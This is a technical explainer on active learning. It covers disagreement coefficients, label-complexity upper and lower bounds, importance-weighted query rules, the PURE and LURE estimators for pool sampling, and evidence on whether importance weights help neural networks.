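A small θ means that classifiers close to the best one can differ from it only in a small part of the population, so the learner can ignore the rest. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines θ using only radii above the target error ε, because a learner that has reached ε can stop.

For thresholds on a line, θ is 2. A threshold to the right of the best one differs from it only on the points between them, so the thresholds within r on that side cover a stretch holding a share r of the population. The same is true on the left, so the disagreement region has size 2r, and its ratio to r is 2. This calculation does not depend on the shape of the distribution, and Langford's lecture slides, *Active Learning*, give θ = 2 for any data distribution. Once all the surviving thresholds are within 1% of the best one, the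 learner queries at most 2% of the stream.

Intervals on a line are a much harder class. Each classifier labels the points inside its interval + and all others −. Suppose the best classifier labels everything −. An interval covering 1% of the population differs from it on only 1% of the points, but such intervals together cover the whole population. The same is true for any smaller radius r, so the disagreement region still has size 1, and θ is 1/ε when its definition covers only radii above ε. A learner that queries wherever the remaining classifiers disagree must query almost every point, because each − label rules out only the intervals that contain that point.

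Linear classifiers lie between these cases. Langford gives θ ≤ √d for linear classifiers through the origin when the data are uniform in d dimensions, so θ is at most 10 with 100 features. For linear classifiers in general, when the data have a smooth density that stays away from zero, θ is at most a constant times d, where the constant depends on the best classifier.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses a related quantity, the star number, which does not depend on the distribution. It is the largest number of points that some classifier in the class can label so that flipping any one label gives the labels of another classifier in the class. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. On separable data, active learning needs clearly fewer labels than random sampling if the star number is far below d/ε, where d is the VC dimension.

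### From the coefficient to the number of labels

Let η be the error of the best classifier, h\*, and suppose that every surviving classifier has an error of at most η + s. A survivor can differ from h\* only where one of the two is wrong, so they differ on at most a share r = η + (η + s) = 2η + s of the population. The learner therefore queries at most a share θr = θ(2η + s) of the points that arrive. The excess s shrinks as the learner sees more data, but the 2θη term remains.

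Over T points, the number of labels therefore has a part proportional to ηT and a part from summing the excesses. With the label-inferring learner of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, the excess shrinks roughly like 1/t on separable data, so its sum grows only logarithmically. Their bound is of order ηT + d log² T when θ is bounded. The slack in loss-weighting shrinks like 1/√t even on separable data, so its sum grows like √T.

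This is the form of Theorem 7 in the original paper by Beygelzimer and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2009. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the expected number of labels that loss-weighting requests in T steps is at most

4θ · K · (L\*T + O(√(T ln(|H|T/δ)))).

Here L\* is the smallest expected loss in the class, and θ is a generalized coefficient that measures differences in loss instead of disagreements about labels. K is the slope asymmetry of the loss function. If two classifiers give the same point the scores z and z′, their losses may differ by one amount when the label is + and by another when it is −. K is the largest ratio of the bigger difference to the smaller one over all z and z′. It appears in the bound because the learner sets its query probability using the label that makes the difference largest, but the label it receives may be the one with the smaller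 difference.

- For zero-one loss, K is 1, since both differences are 0 or both are 1.
- For logistic loss, K is at most 1 + e^B if the scores lie between −B and B. This is about 3.7 for B = 1 and about 149 for B = 5, so the bound weakens quickly if the classifiers can be very confident.
- For hinge loss, which is 1 − yz when that is positive and 0 otherwise, K is infinite. Moving a score from 1 to 2 does not change the loss if the label is +, but it adds 1 if the label is −.

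When K is infinite, the theorem gives no bound, but the learner may still save labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues use squared loss, which also has infinite slope asymmetry, in their example where most of the population lies at a single point. If the other points make up 5% of the population, loss-weighting needs only a twentieth of the labels a random sample needs to reach the same loss.

For thresholds under zero-one loss, 4θK is 8, so the linear term is 8ηT. Once η reaches 12.5%, this term is at least T, and the theorem no longer guarantees any saving. On separable data, η is zero and only the square-root term remains. If an ordinary learner needs a million labels, that term is roughly a thousand before constants and logarithms, far more than the 20 labels binary search needs.

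### A cost that no learner can avoid

Better analysis cannot remove the ηT term in general. In 2006, Matti Kääriäinen proved that for any hypothesis class there is a population on which every active learner needs about η²/ε² labels to get within ε of the best error η. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this lower bound to the order of dη²/ε² when η ≤ 1/4 and ε ≤ η/2.

The construction uses d points that the class can label in every possible way. Any class with VC dimension d has such points. One point holds most of the population, and its label is always +. The other d − 1 points split a total probability of β = 2(η + 2ε) equally, and their labels are random. At each of these points, the label is + with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, where γ = ε/(η + 2ε), and the learner does not know which of the two applies.

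The best classifier predicts the likelier label at every point and still has an error of β(1/2 − γ) = η. Predicting the less likely label at one of these points raises the error there by 2γ, so a learner that does this at a quarter of the points has an error of at least η + β · 2γ/4 = η + ε. To do better, it must find the likelier label at more than three-quarters of the points. Finding the likelier label at one point takes on the order of 1/γ² labels, and labels at one point give no information about the others. The learner therefore needs on the order of d/γ² labels, which is the same order as dη²/ε².

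An ordinary learner faces the same biased coins, but only a fraction β of its random labels come from them. The rest come from the heavy point, where the label is always +, so the learner needs on the order of dη/ε² labels. The active learner saves labels by not querying the heavy point again. It saves less when η is large, because the heavy point is then a smaller part of the population.

For example, take linear classifiers with nine features and an offset, which have a VC dimension of 10, and allow an excess error ε of 1%. Ignoring constants, the two formulas give these numbers:

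| Best achievable error η | Random labels, dη/ε² | Active learner, dη²/ε² | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 50 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 20 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 6,250 | 4 |

The saving factor is 1/η and does not depend on ε. Halving ε quadruples both label counts, whereas on separable data the advantage of binary search grows as ε shrinks. This is why *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) can say that active learning gives no gain in label complexity in the worst case. The constant factor in the table can still save a lot of money.

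The right-hand formula is a lower limit, and a disagreement-based learner may need about θ times as many labels. This factor only doubles the count for thresholds, but for linear classifiers with θ = 10 and η = 10%, it cancels the whole saving in the bound.

The labels in this construction are expensive because they are almost coin tosses. Real problems can be easier. In their 2010 paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues analyze a low-noise condition, under which a classifier with nearly the best error must also agree with the best classifier almost everywhere:

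Pr(h(x) ≠ h\*(x)) ≤ κ · (err(h) − η)^α, with κ > 0 and 0 < α ≤ 1.

The number of labels then grows roughly like n^(1−α/2) over n points instead of linearly. The four-group example satisfies this condition with α = 1 and κ = 3. The threshold at 50 differs from the one at 11 on 7.5% of the population and has 2.5 points more error, and no other threshold has a higher ratio of disagreement to extra error. The learner's label count in that example eventually grows only like √n, even though η is 2.5%. In the biased-coin construction, the ratio is 1/(2γ), which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

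Letting the classifier abstain, with a loss slightly below that of a random guess, also saves labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* reports algorithms for this setting whose label count grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

### The first experiments

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested loss-weighting in their original paper on images of handwritten 3s and 5s. They used 1,000 images of each digit for training and 1,000 for testing, reduced each image to 25 numbers, and trained linear classifiers under logistic loss. After 2,000 images, the active learner had requested less than a third of the labels, and its test error and test loss were very similar to those of an ordinary learner trained on every label.

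The slack in this experiment was smaller than the theory requires. Beygelzimer and colleagues used √(d/t) in one version and 1/√t in another, which are about 0.11 and 0.02 after 2,000 points. The formula in the proof gives 0.36 at that stage, even for a class of only 1,000 classifiers. With that much slack, the learner would have ruled out fewer classifiers and queried more often.

They also tried the cruder rule that uses ten decision trees in place of the version space. On the same images, it matched an ordinary learner with 65.6% of the labels. On five other standard data sets, the results were as follows:

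| Data set | Training / test points | Share of labels queried | Error, active | Error, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 4,000 / 2,000 | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| letter | 14,000 / 6,000 | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| pima | 538 / 230 | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| spambase | 3,221 / 1,380 | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| yeast | 1,000 / 500 | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

This rule labels the first tenth of the data and then queries each point with a probability of at least 0.1, so it uses at least about 19% of the labels. It came close to that minimum only on adult and spambase. On letter, the active learner used three-quarters of the labels and its error rose by 0.8 percentage points, or 48 more mistakes on the test set. Each of those error rates has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the rise could be chance. The apparent gain on pima is seven test cases and could also be chance.

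Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that the method cut the number of labels substantially in every experiment, with no loss of performance for the same number of points seen. But that comparison favors the active learner, because a learner with a random third of the labels might have done almost as well as one with all of them if its error had already stopped falling by then.

Their 2010 paper made the stricter comparison by plotting error against the number of labels queried. It used decision trees and the newer rule that does not need a version space. The active learner was barely better than random sampling on 4,000 images of 3s and 5s, moderately better on 60,000 images of all ten digits, and substantially better on 5,000 records from KDDCUP99. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that KDDCUP99 is much less noisy than the task with 3s and 5s, which fits a bound that grows with η. On the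 digits, the active learner also seemed to behave like random sampling at first, as one would expect when θ is large at wide radii and falls later.

None of these counts reflects how long a label takes to produce. In the comments on the post by Hsu and Langford, a researcher who works on text reported that annotators took about six times as long per word to label selected words as to label whole sentences. Labelling selected words still gave better results, because whole sentences contain so many uninformative words, but it saved much less time than the number of labels saved would suggest.

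### Later algorithms

The 2010 rule, which compares two classifiers at each new point, requests at most about 2θηn labels in expectation after n points, plus terms that grow like √(n log n). This bound is comparable to the one for loss-weighting but somewhat worse than those for learners that infer labels. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) describes an algorithm that, unlike the 2010 rule, never queries outside the disagreement region. It can also query rarely at points inside the region where a label would help little in finding the best classifier. Under low noise and with a bounded θ, its label count grows with n at the best possible rate, which the 2010 rule does not achieve.

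Langford describes how the 2010 rule works in Vowpal Wabbit, a program for fast online learning. Training a second classifier for every point would be too slow. If Δ is the gap in weighted error between the two classifiers, then tΔ is the importance weight that a single example with the opposite label would need in order to flip the current prediction. Vowpal Wabbit estimates this as the number of gradient updates needed for the flip. For squared loss and a prediction h(x) between 0 and 1, the estimate is

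tΔ ≈ (1/learning rate) · ln(max{h(x), 1 − h(x)} / 0.5).

A prediction of 0.9 gives a logarithm of 0.59, and a prediction of 0.55 gives 0.095. Since the query probability is proportional to 1/Δ² once the gap is large enough, the learner is about 38 times as likely to query the point predicted at 0.55. Like uncertainty sampling, this rule favors uncertain points, but the learner can still query points it predicts confidently, and it gives them large weights when it does. The program returns the weight 1/p with each request for a label.

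In another method, described in Langford's slides, the learner can ask a person to search for an example that contradicts every classifier in the version space. The learner starts with a simple class and moves to a richer one when the search succeeds. This can reduce the number of label queries exponentially. For example, finding a hidden interval would take about 1/ε random labels, but a search can locate it with one positive example. Binary search can then find its two ends.

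*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) compares its algorithm's label count with that of the best algorithm for the same problem, instead of using θ. Its algorithm needs at most on the order of log|H| times as many labels, which is a factor of about seven for 1,000 classifiers, ignoring constants.

Hsu and Langford had asked whether the gap between the upper and lower bounds would close. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) that the gap closes for the leading term. His algorithm needs fewer labels than random sampling for every hypothesis class when the data are not separable, by a factor proportional to η. The leading term no longer contains θ or any similar quantity, so the savings in the table above do not require an easy class.

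The leading term accounts for most of the labels only when ε is small compared with η. If both are 1%, η²/ε² is 1, but finding a hidden interval of that size still takes on the order of 100 labels. Finding a missed group can therefore use up much of a small labeling budget.

### How small query probabilities raise the variance

A low query probability saves labels but makes the weighted estimate noisier. A point with loss ℓ and query probability p adds a term with variance ℓ²(1/p − 1) to the weighted sum. When ℓ = 1, the variance is 9 for p = 0.1 and 99 for p = 0.01.

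In the four-group example, the estimated error of the threshold at 50 depends only on the labels from group 2. The table shows how much this estimate varies over a stream of 10,000 points, 500 of them from group 2, when the true error is 5%.

| Query probability in group 2 | Expected labels from group 2 | Standard deviation of the estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.7 points |
| 0.01 | 5 | 2.2 points |
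| 0.001 | 0.5 | 7.1 points |

The learner has to detect a 2.5-point difference between the two thresholds, and at p = 0.01 the noise is almost that large. At p = 0.001 the learner will often have no labels from group 2.

A probability floor limits the variance directly, and loss-weighting limits it for the differences between surviving classifiers. The 2010 rule has neither protection, and in the worst case it guarantees only that the query probability at step k is at least 1/k^k. But Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the query probability was at least 1/2 at every earlier point where the learner's current classifier and the best one disagree. Weights above 2 therefore occur only where these two classifiers agree, and their losses at those points cancel in the comparison.

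This protects the choice between classifiers from the large weights, but the estimated error of any single classifier still includes them. The proof also assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the smallest weighted error, so it does not cover the approximation in Vowpal Wabbit.

All these bounds depend on the size or the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, which makes them nearly useless for large neural networks. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, May 2026) gives a bound for importance-weighted stream learners that is based on how much the classifier produced by training depends on the particular points the learner received. The analysis uses two independent candidate points at every step and a fair coin that decides which one the learner receives. If the final classifier's loss on one of the candidates gives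 little information about how the coin landed, the learner has not fitted itself closely to the points it received.

Let Iₜ be the information that this loss carries about the coin at step t, given the learner's history and both candidates. Futami and Fujisawa prove that the expected gap between the final classifier's true loss and its weighted training loss is at most

(2/(p_min · n)) · Σ √(2Iₜ).

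This bounds the overfitting bias, which remains after the weights have removed the sampling bias. The bound depends heavily on the probability floor. Suppose Iₜ is 0.0001 at every step, about 0.014% of the information in a fair coin toss. The bound is then 2.8 percentage points if the learner queries every point, and 28 points with a floor of 0.1. The theorem covers only losses between 0 and 1, and it limits the gap on average over many runs, so the gap in a single run can exceed the bound.

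## How are the weights computed for a fixed pool, and do they help neural networks?

In a pool, unlike in a stream, the learner draws one point per round from those still unlabelled, so the query probabilities in a round add up to one, and each point leaves the pool once it has a label. Because points leave the pool, plain inverse-probability weights no longer give the right loss on average. Farquhar and colleagues showed why and derived two replacements, the "plain" and the "levelled" unbiased risk estimators, or PURE and LURE. (Risk is another word for expected loss.)

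Let N be the size of the pool, M the number of labels the learner requests, and q_m the probability with which it drew its m-th point. The plain weight is w_m = 1/(N q_m), the ratio of the probability under a uniform draw from the full pool, 1/N, to the actual probability, q_m. The plain estimate is the average of w_m times the loss over the M labeled points.

### Three points and two draws

Suppose a pool holds three points, A, B and C, and a fixed classifier has losses of 0, 0 and 3 on them. Its average loss is 1, and the learner must estimate this average from two labels. C seems hard, so the learner starts with query probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. After the first draw, it rescales the probabilities of the two remaining points so that they add up to one. If it drew A first, B has probability 1/3 and C has 2/3.

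Only C has any loss, so the estimate depends on when the learner draws C. It draws C first with probability 1/2 and second with probability 1/3, and misses it with probability 1/6.

Without weights, the estimate is 1.5 whenever the learner draws C, so it averages 5/6 × 1.5 = 1.25. This is too high because the learner favours the hard point.

With plain weights, C has a weight of 2/3 if it comes first, so its loss counts as 2 and the estimate is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. If C comes second, its weight is 1/2, its loss counts as 1.5 and the estimate is 0.75. The average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.75, which is too low.

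The first draw alone would be right on average, since C contributes 2 half of the time. The second draw contributes 1.5 a third of the time, which averages only 0.5, because in half of all runs C has already left the pool, leaving only zero losses. In general, the m-th draw estimates the total loss of the remaining points divided by N, so it omits the points already labelled.

The shortfall grows with the share of the pool that has labels. If the learner draws uniformly from 1,000 points, the plain estimate after 500 labels averages about 75% of the true loss. Plain weights also favour classifiers whose mistakes fall on points the learner tends to draw early, because those points lose more of their weight. For example, a classifier with a loss of 3 on A and 0 elsewhere has the same true loss of 1 as the classifier that fails on C, but its plain estimate averages 0.875, compared with 0.75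 for the classifier that fails on C.

One way around the problem is to sample with replacement. Farquhar and colleagues report that Ganti and Gray (2012) did this, but the learner then has to train on duplicates, and the method overweights points drawn early. Ganti and Gray proved consistency only for linear models that fit noiseless labels exactly, which excludes the cases where sampling bias is most harmful.

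### PURE: adding back the labelled points

PURE uses the fact that the learner already knows the losses on the points that have left the pool. In round m, the query probabilities cancel, as they do in a stream:

Σ q(n) × ℓₙ/(N q(n)) = (1/N) Σ ℓₙ,

where both sums run over the points still in the pool. The missing part is the same sum over the m − 1 points with labels, and the learner can compute it exactly. It therefore forms

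a_m = w_m ℓ_m + (1/N)(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_{m−1}),

where ℓ_m is the loss on the m-th point drawn. Each a_m averages to the loss on the whole pool, whatever the learner drew before. PURE is the mean of a₁ to a_M. If the learner draws C first, a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 0 + 3/3 = 1, so PURE gives 1.5. If it draws C second, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 1.5, so PURE gives 0.75. The average over all draws is 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 1.

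PURE's drawback is that a label's weight depends on when the learner acquired it. The m-th loss appears once with weight w_m and again with weight 1/N in each of the M − m later terms, so its total weight is 1/(N q_m) + (M − m)/N. If the learner draws uniformly, there is no bias to correct and every weight should be 1, but PURE gives the m-th label a weight of 1 + (M − 2m + 1)/N. With 500 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first label counts for about 1.5 and the last for about 0.5. These errors cancel on average, but the uneven weights make the estimate noisier than necessary.

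### LURE: the same average weight in every round

Since each a_m is unbiased, so is any weighted average of them, as long as its coefficients c_m are fixed in advance. Farquhar and colleagues chose coefficients that give a label an average weight of 1 in whichever round the learner buys it. With coefficients c_m, the m-th loss has a total weight of

v_m = c_m w_m + (1/N)(c_{m+1} + … + c_M).

In round m there are N − m + 1 points left, and each adds q × 1/(Nq) = 1/N to the average of w_m. Setting the average of v_m to 1 gives an equation for every round:

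c_m (N − m + 1)/N + (c_{m+1} + … + c_M)/N = 1.

In the last round the bracket is empty, so c_M = N/(N − M + 1). Subtracting the equation for round m + 1 from the equation for round m gives c_m = c_{m+1} (N − m − 1)/(N − m + 1). Working backwards from the last round,

c_m = N(N − M) / ((N − m)(N − m + 1)).

These coefficients add up to M, so the weighted average divides by M. Substituting them into v_m gives the LURE weight and the estimate:

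v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1),

LURE = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m.

The fraction 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) is the point's chance of being drawn in round m under uniform sampling, divided by its actual chance. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) pulls the weight towards 1 as the labels cover more of the pool, because there is less left to correct. If a learner labels 1,000 points from a pool of 10,000, the first label gets a weight of 0.19 if its point was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely.

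In the three-point pool, C has a LURE weight of 5/6 if it comes first and 3/4 if it comes second. The table compares the four estimates. The typical error is the square root of the average squared distance from the true value of 1.

| Outcome | Probability | No weights | Plain weights | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C drawn first | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| C drawn second | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
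| C not drawn | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical error | | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

LURE is correct on average, but its estimate in any single run has some error. In this tiny pool, plain weights come slightly closer in a typical run because their estimates vary less. That advantage disappears in larger pools. If the learner labels the same share of the pool as it grows, the spread of LURE's estimates shrinks to zero, but the bias of the plain estimate remains.

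Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE has no more variance than PURE under a mild condition, roughly that the weighted losses do not become more variable in later rounds. They recommend LURE in every case.

### What the query rule must provide

LURE requires every unlabelled point with nonzero loss to have some chance of selection in every round. Otherwise the estimate leaves out the losses on points the learner can never draw, as with the missed group in the four-group example. In the three-point pool, a learner that could never draw C would always estimate the loss as 0, although the true loss is 3/3 = 1. For LURE to converge to the true loss, the query probabilities must also stay above some fixed fraction of 1/N, which is the equivalent of a probability floor for a pool.

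The usual query loop breaks this requirement in every round, because it always takes the top-ranked point. Setting q = 1 for every query would give the mth one a LURE weight of (M − m + 1)/(N − m + 1), which is never more than M/N. With 100 labels from a pool of 10,000, no weight would exceed 0.01, so the estimated loss would be less than 1% of the average loss on the queried points. LURE therefore cannot correct the sampling bias in data already collected by a deterministic rule.

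The learner has to randomise its choices as it makes them. If it takes a uniformly random point 10% of the time and the top-ranked point otherwise, no LURE weight exceeds 10. It can also use a softmax rule, q ∝ e^(Ts), where q is the probability of choosing a point, s is the point's score, and T is a constant that Farquhar and colleagues call the temperature. As T increases from zero, the choice shifts from uniform to almost always the top-ranked point.

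The ideal proposal, meaning the best possible set of query probabilities, makes each point's probability proportional to its loss:

q(n) = ℓₙ / (total loss of the points still in the pool).

With these probabilities, PURE and LURE equal the pool's average loss exactly in every run. In the three-point pool, the learner would always draw C first. C would have a LURE weight of 2/3, and the estimate would be (2/3 × 3 + 0)/2 = 1. The learner could not draw A or B in the first round, but this does no harm because their losses are zero.

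A learner cannot follow this rule because computing the losses requires the labels. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes the usual substitute, in which a second model predicts the labels and the learner uses the expected loss under those predictions. If the predictions are poor, the weights are still correct but vary more. Each weight is also fixed when the learner draws the point, so badly chosen probabilities in early rounds can keep the variance high, as *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) points out.

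The ideal rule applies to measuring the loss of one fixed classifier, but training uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter. For a single parameter, the ideal probability of sampling a point is proportional to the size of that parameter's gradient at the point. Different parameters need different probabilities, so no single rule is ideal for training a whole network.

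### Training results

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the weights on linear regression. The pool had 101 points, five in a small cluster near −1 and the other 96 in two large clusters between 0 and 1.5. The true relation was a wavy curve that no straight line could follow. The learner favoured points far from those it had already drawn, so the small cluster was heavily over-represented. Without weights, the fitted line was pulled towards that cluster. With PURE or LURE weights, it was close to the line fitted to all 101 labelled points. Results were similar when the learner instead took the farthest point 90% of the time and a random point otherwise.

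The second test used a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. The network had about 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. To imitate difficult conditions, Farquhar and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images and removed images of some digits, leaving 100 times as many zeros as nines. The learner started with ten labelled images chosen at random and added one at a time, favouring images for which plausible versions of the network gave different predictions. After every three additions, they trained separate networks on the same images, one without weights, one with PURE and one with LURE.

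The weighted networks had a slightly higher test loss, and the weights hurt their accuracy a little more. The difference was small compared with the variation between runs, but statistically significant over 45 runs. The networks were also slightly worse with weights on a balanced version of the digits and on FashionMNIST, which contains images of clothing. With Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less compute and drops random parts of the network at prediction time, performance was about the same with and without weights. Using LURE during the query loop as well as for the final training made no noticeable difference.

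This result was surprising because the weights had improved the estimate of the loss but produced a slightly worse network. On MNIST, LURE removed the bias, and its variance was similar to or lower than that of the unweighted average.

### The cancellation account

Farquhar and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting bias, which lowers the training loss and so offsets some of the sampling bias. They measure overfitting bias as the true loss minus the LURE estimate on the training points. LURE removes the sampling bias, so they take the remaining difference to come from fitting.

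Suppose a trained network has a true loss of 0.50. Its loss on the training points is 0.30 with correct weights, but without weights the hard points raise it to 0.45. The unweighted training loss is closer to the true loss.

On this account, the effect of the weights depends on the relative size of the sampling bias and the overfitting bias. In linear regression, the overfitting bias was comparatively small, so the weights helped. On MNIST, the two biases were similar in size. On FashionMNIST, the overfitting bias was much larger, so removing the sampling bias should have made little difference.

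Farquhar and colleagues conclude that active learning acts as an accidental form of regularisation, meaning that it keeps a flexible model from fitting its training data too closely. This would explain why active learning has worked for neural networks even though researchers ignored its bias. Of the 15 highly cited papers they checked on the subject, two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

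They offer some rules of thumb for when to use the weights. LURE should help most when the query probabilities are close to ideal, the model is unlikely to overfit and some kinds of point are much rarer than others. It matters less if the training data already differ from the data the model will face. It should nearly always help when the learner only measures a finished model, because there is then no overfitting to offset. Having rare kinds of point is not enough by itself, since the weights made the network worse on the unbalanced digits, where some kinds were clearly much rarer.

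### Weights fade in networks that fit every training point

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives a separate reason to doubt that weights help large networks. It reports that the effect of weights on a classifier fades if training continues after the network has fitted all its training data.

The reason is easiest to see with two training points on a line, a − at position 0 and a + at position 10. The classifier's score is s(x − b), where b is the boundary and s is the steepness. Both points are on the correct side for any b between 0 and 10, but the logistic loss keeps falling as the scores become more extreme, so training keeps increasing s. Now give the − point a weight of 256. For a given steepness, the boundary with the smallest weighted loss is at about

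b = 5 + ln(256)/(2s).

At s = 1 the boundary is near 7.8, well away from the heavily weighted point. At s = 10 it is at 5.3, and at s = 100 it is at 5.03. The weight multiplies the loss by a constant, but the loss shrinks exponentially with s, so the constant matters less as s grows. In the limit, the boundary is midway between the points, as it would be without weights. Byrd and Lipton started from a proof by Soudry and colleagues that linear classifiers behave this way on separable data. The final boundary has the widest gap to the nearest points on either side, and it depends on the points' positions, not their weights.

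Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same happens in ordinary networks. They trained a network on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs and weighted the two classes in 17 ways, with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the two. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which hide some of the random variation.

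The weights still made little difference when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. The classes were then no longer separable in the population, but the network could still fit every training label.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the importance weights' influence by keeping the scores from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some influence, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Dropout, which does not penalise large parameters, had no such effect. Byrd and Lipton object that, with an L2 penalty, the strength of the correction depends on a setting that has nothing to do with sampling. Even if the correct weight is known to be 10, there is no principled way to choose the penalty that gives it the intended effect.

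Stopping training early, as many people do, also preserves the effect of the weights. Fine-tuning BERT usually takes three or four passes through the data, but on a paraphrase recognition task, its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore change a language model fine-tuned for the usual number of passes, even if they would not change the model that training eventually reaches.

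In a further experiment, closer to active learning, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training images of one class and weighted the loss to make up for the missing ones. Even with the weights, the network assigned more test images to the class with more training images. An active learner also changes which points are in the training set, so weights may be unable to undo the effect of its choices in a network that trains to a perfect fit. However, the weights in these experiments applied to whole classes and were not based on individual query probabilities.

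Later theory supports the basic finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained it formally using the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises their result as showing that common weighted losses do not change the model that training ends up with, but that the weights can speed up training on imbalanced data. It also reports that Sagawa and colleagues found larger models less sensitive to weights than smaller ones.

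*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project with synthetic data, found that the weights had the same early effect, which then faded and partly returned under an L2 penalty. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase in which weights still matter. Other researchers changed the loss. According to *Thumb on the Scale*, Kini and colleagues showed that a "vector scaling" loss, which adjusts the classifier's scores by class, can succeed where ordinary weights fail. Lai and Muthukumar found that adjusting the margins, the distances from the boundary to the points, can help large models on data that differ from their training set.

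### How well does the cancellation account hold up?

The biases measured on MNIST have the signs and sizes that this explanation requires. Farquhar still calls it a hypothesis in his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), and his results do not fit it perfectly. On FashionMNIST, overfitting bias was much larger than sampling bias, so the weights should have made almost no difference, but the weighted networks were slightly worse there too.

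The argument also has a gap. The two biases cancel in the value of the training loss, but training depends on how the loss ranks different parameter settings. If sampling bias raised the loss of every setting by 0.15, the training loss would be closer to the truth, but the learner would still choose the same network. The explanation requires over-sampling hard points to raise the loss more for settings that overfit than for those that do not. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this directly.

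Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tried to use the account to make the weights useful. They chose depth uncertainty networks, which average the predictions of shallow and deep versions of one network and can rely on the shallow versions when data are scarce. A network that overfits less should have less bias to cancel, so LURE should improve it. They used nine standard regression data sets, such as house prices and concrete strength, and repeated most experiments 40 times.

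Depth uncertainty networks overfit less than networks with Monte Carlo dropout, and LURE removed the sampling bias from the loss estimates. But training with LURE had almost no effect on the test loss. Murray and colleagues took this as evidence against the cancellation account.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Murray and colleagues contradict themselves on whether overfitting bias in these networks is larger than sampling bias. They report that it is larger on the data sets they show, but elsewhere their argument depends on it being much smaller. If it is larger, then according to the cancellation account the weights should make little difference, which is what they found.

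Murray and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the standard division of a model's expected error into squared bias and variance. They argue that overfitting is part of the variance, because a flexible model changes too much from one training set to another. Squared bias and variance are both positive, so adding them cannot make one cancel the other. On this view, LURE removes some bias, but its uneven weights add variance that roughly offsets the gain. Linear regression gains because a few points are enough to determine a line, so the weights add little variance.

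Uneven weights can make the loss very noisy when there are few labels. Suppose 49 of 50 labels have a weight of 0.5 and the last has a weight of 25.5. The weights average 1, as they should, but the weighted loss varies about as much as one based on four equally weighted labels. In such cases people often soften the weights. Kimura and Hino describe two methods, both of which accept some bias to reduce variance. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, so a power of 0.5 turns a weight of 100 into 10. The other mixes the target distribution into the denominator of the weight, which limits how large the weight can get. With a 10% share of the target distribution, a weight of 100 becomes about 9, and no weight can exceed 10. Softening would not show which explanation is right, because it both lowers the variance and leaves some sampling bias in place to offset overfitting.

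The variance explanation also has problems. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, LURE had a higher variance than the unweighted loss in linear regression, where it helped training, and a similar or lower variance on MNIST, where it hurt. However, these figures describe the variance of a fixed model's loss, not the variation between trained models. The fixed MNIST network had been trained on 1,000 images, whereas the active learner started with ten. A network trained on so few labels probably predicts much less accurately which images have a high loss, so its weights may add more variance than the measurements suggest.

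Murray and colleagues, who used a temperature of 10, also suggest that Farquhar and colleagues' linear regression results may be unreliable because they came from a temperature of 10,000, at which the query rule is almost deterministic. But Farquhar and colleagues list 10,000 for their neural networks. Their linear regression used a different rule, based on distances, with a temperature of 1. If near-deterministic queries are a problem, that would cast doubt on the neural network results instead. Farquhar and colleagues tried temperatures from 1,000 to 20,000 and saw a similar pattern throughout, although very high temperatures made the estimates noisier.

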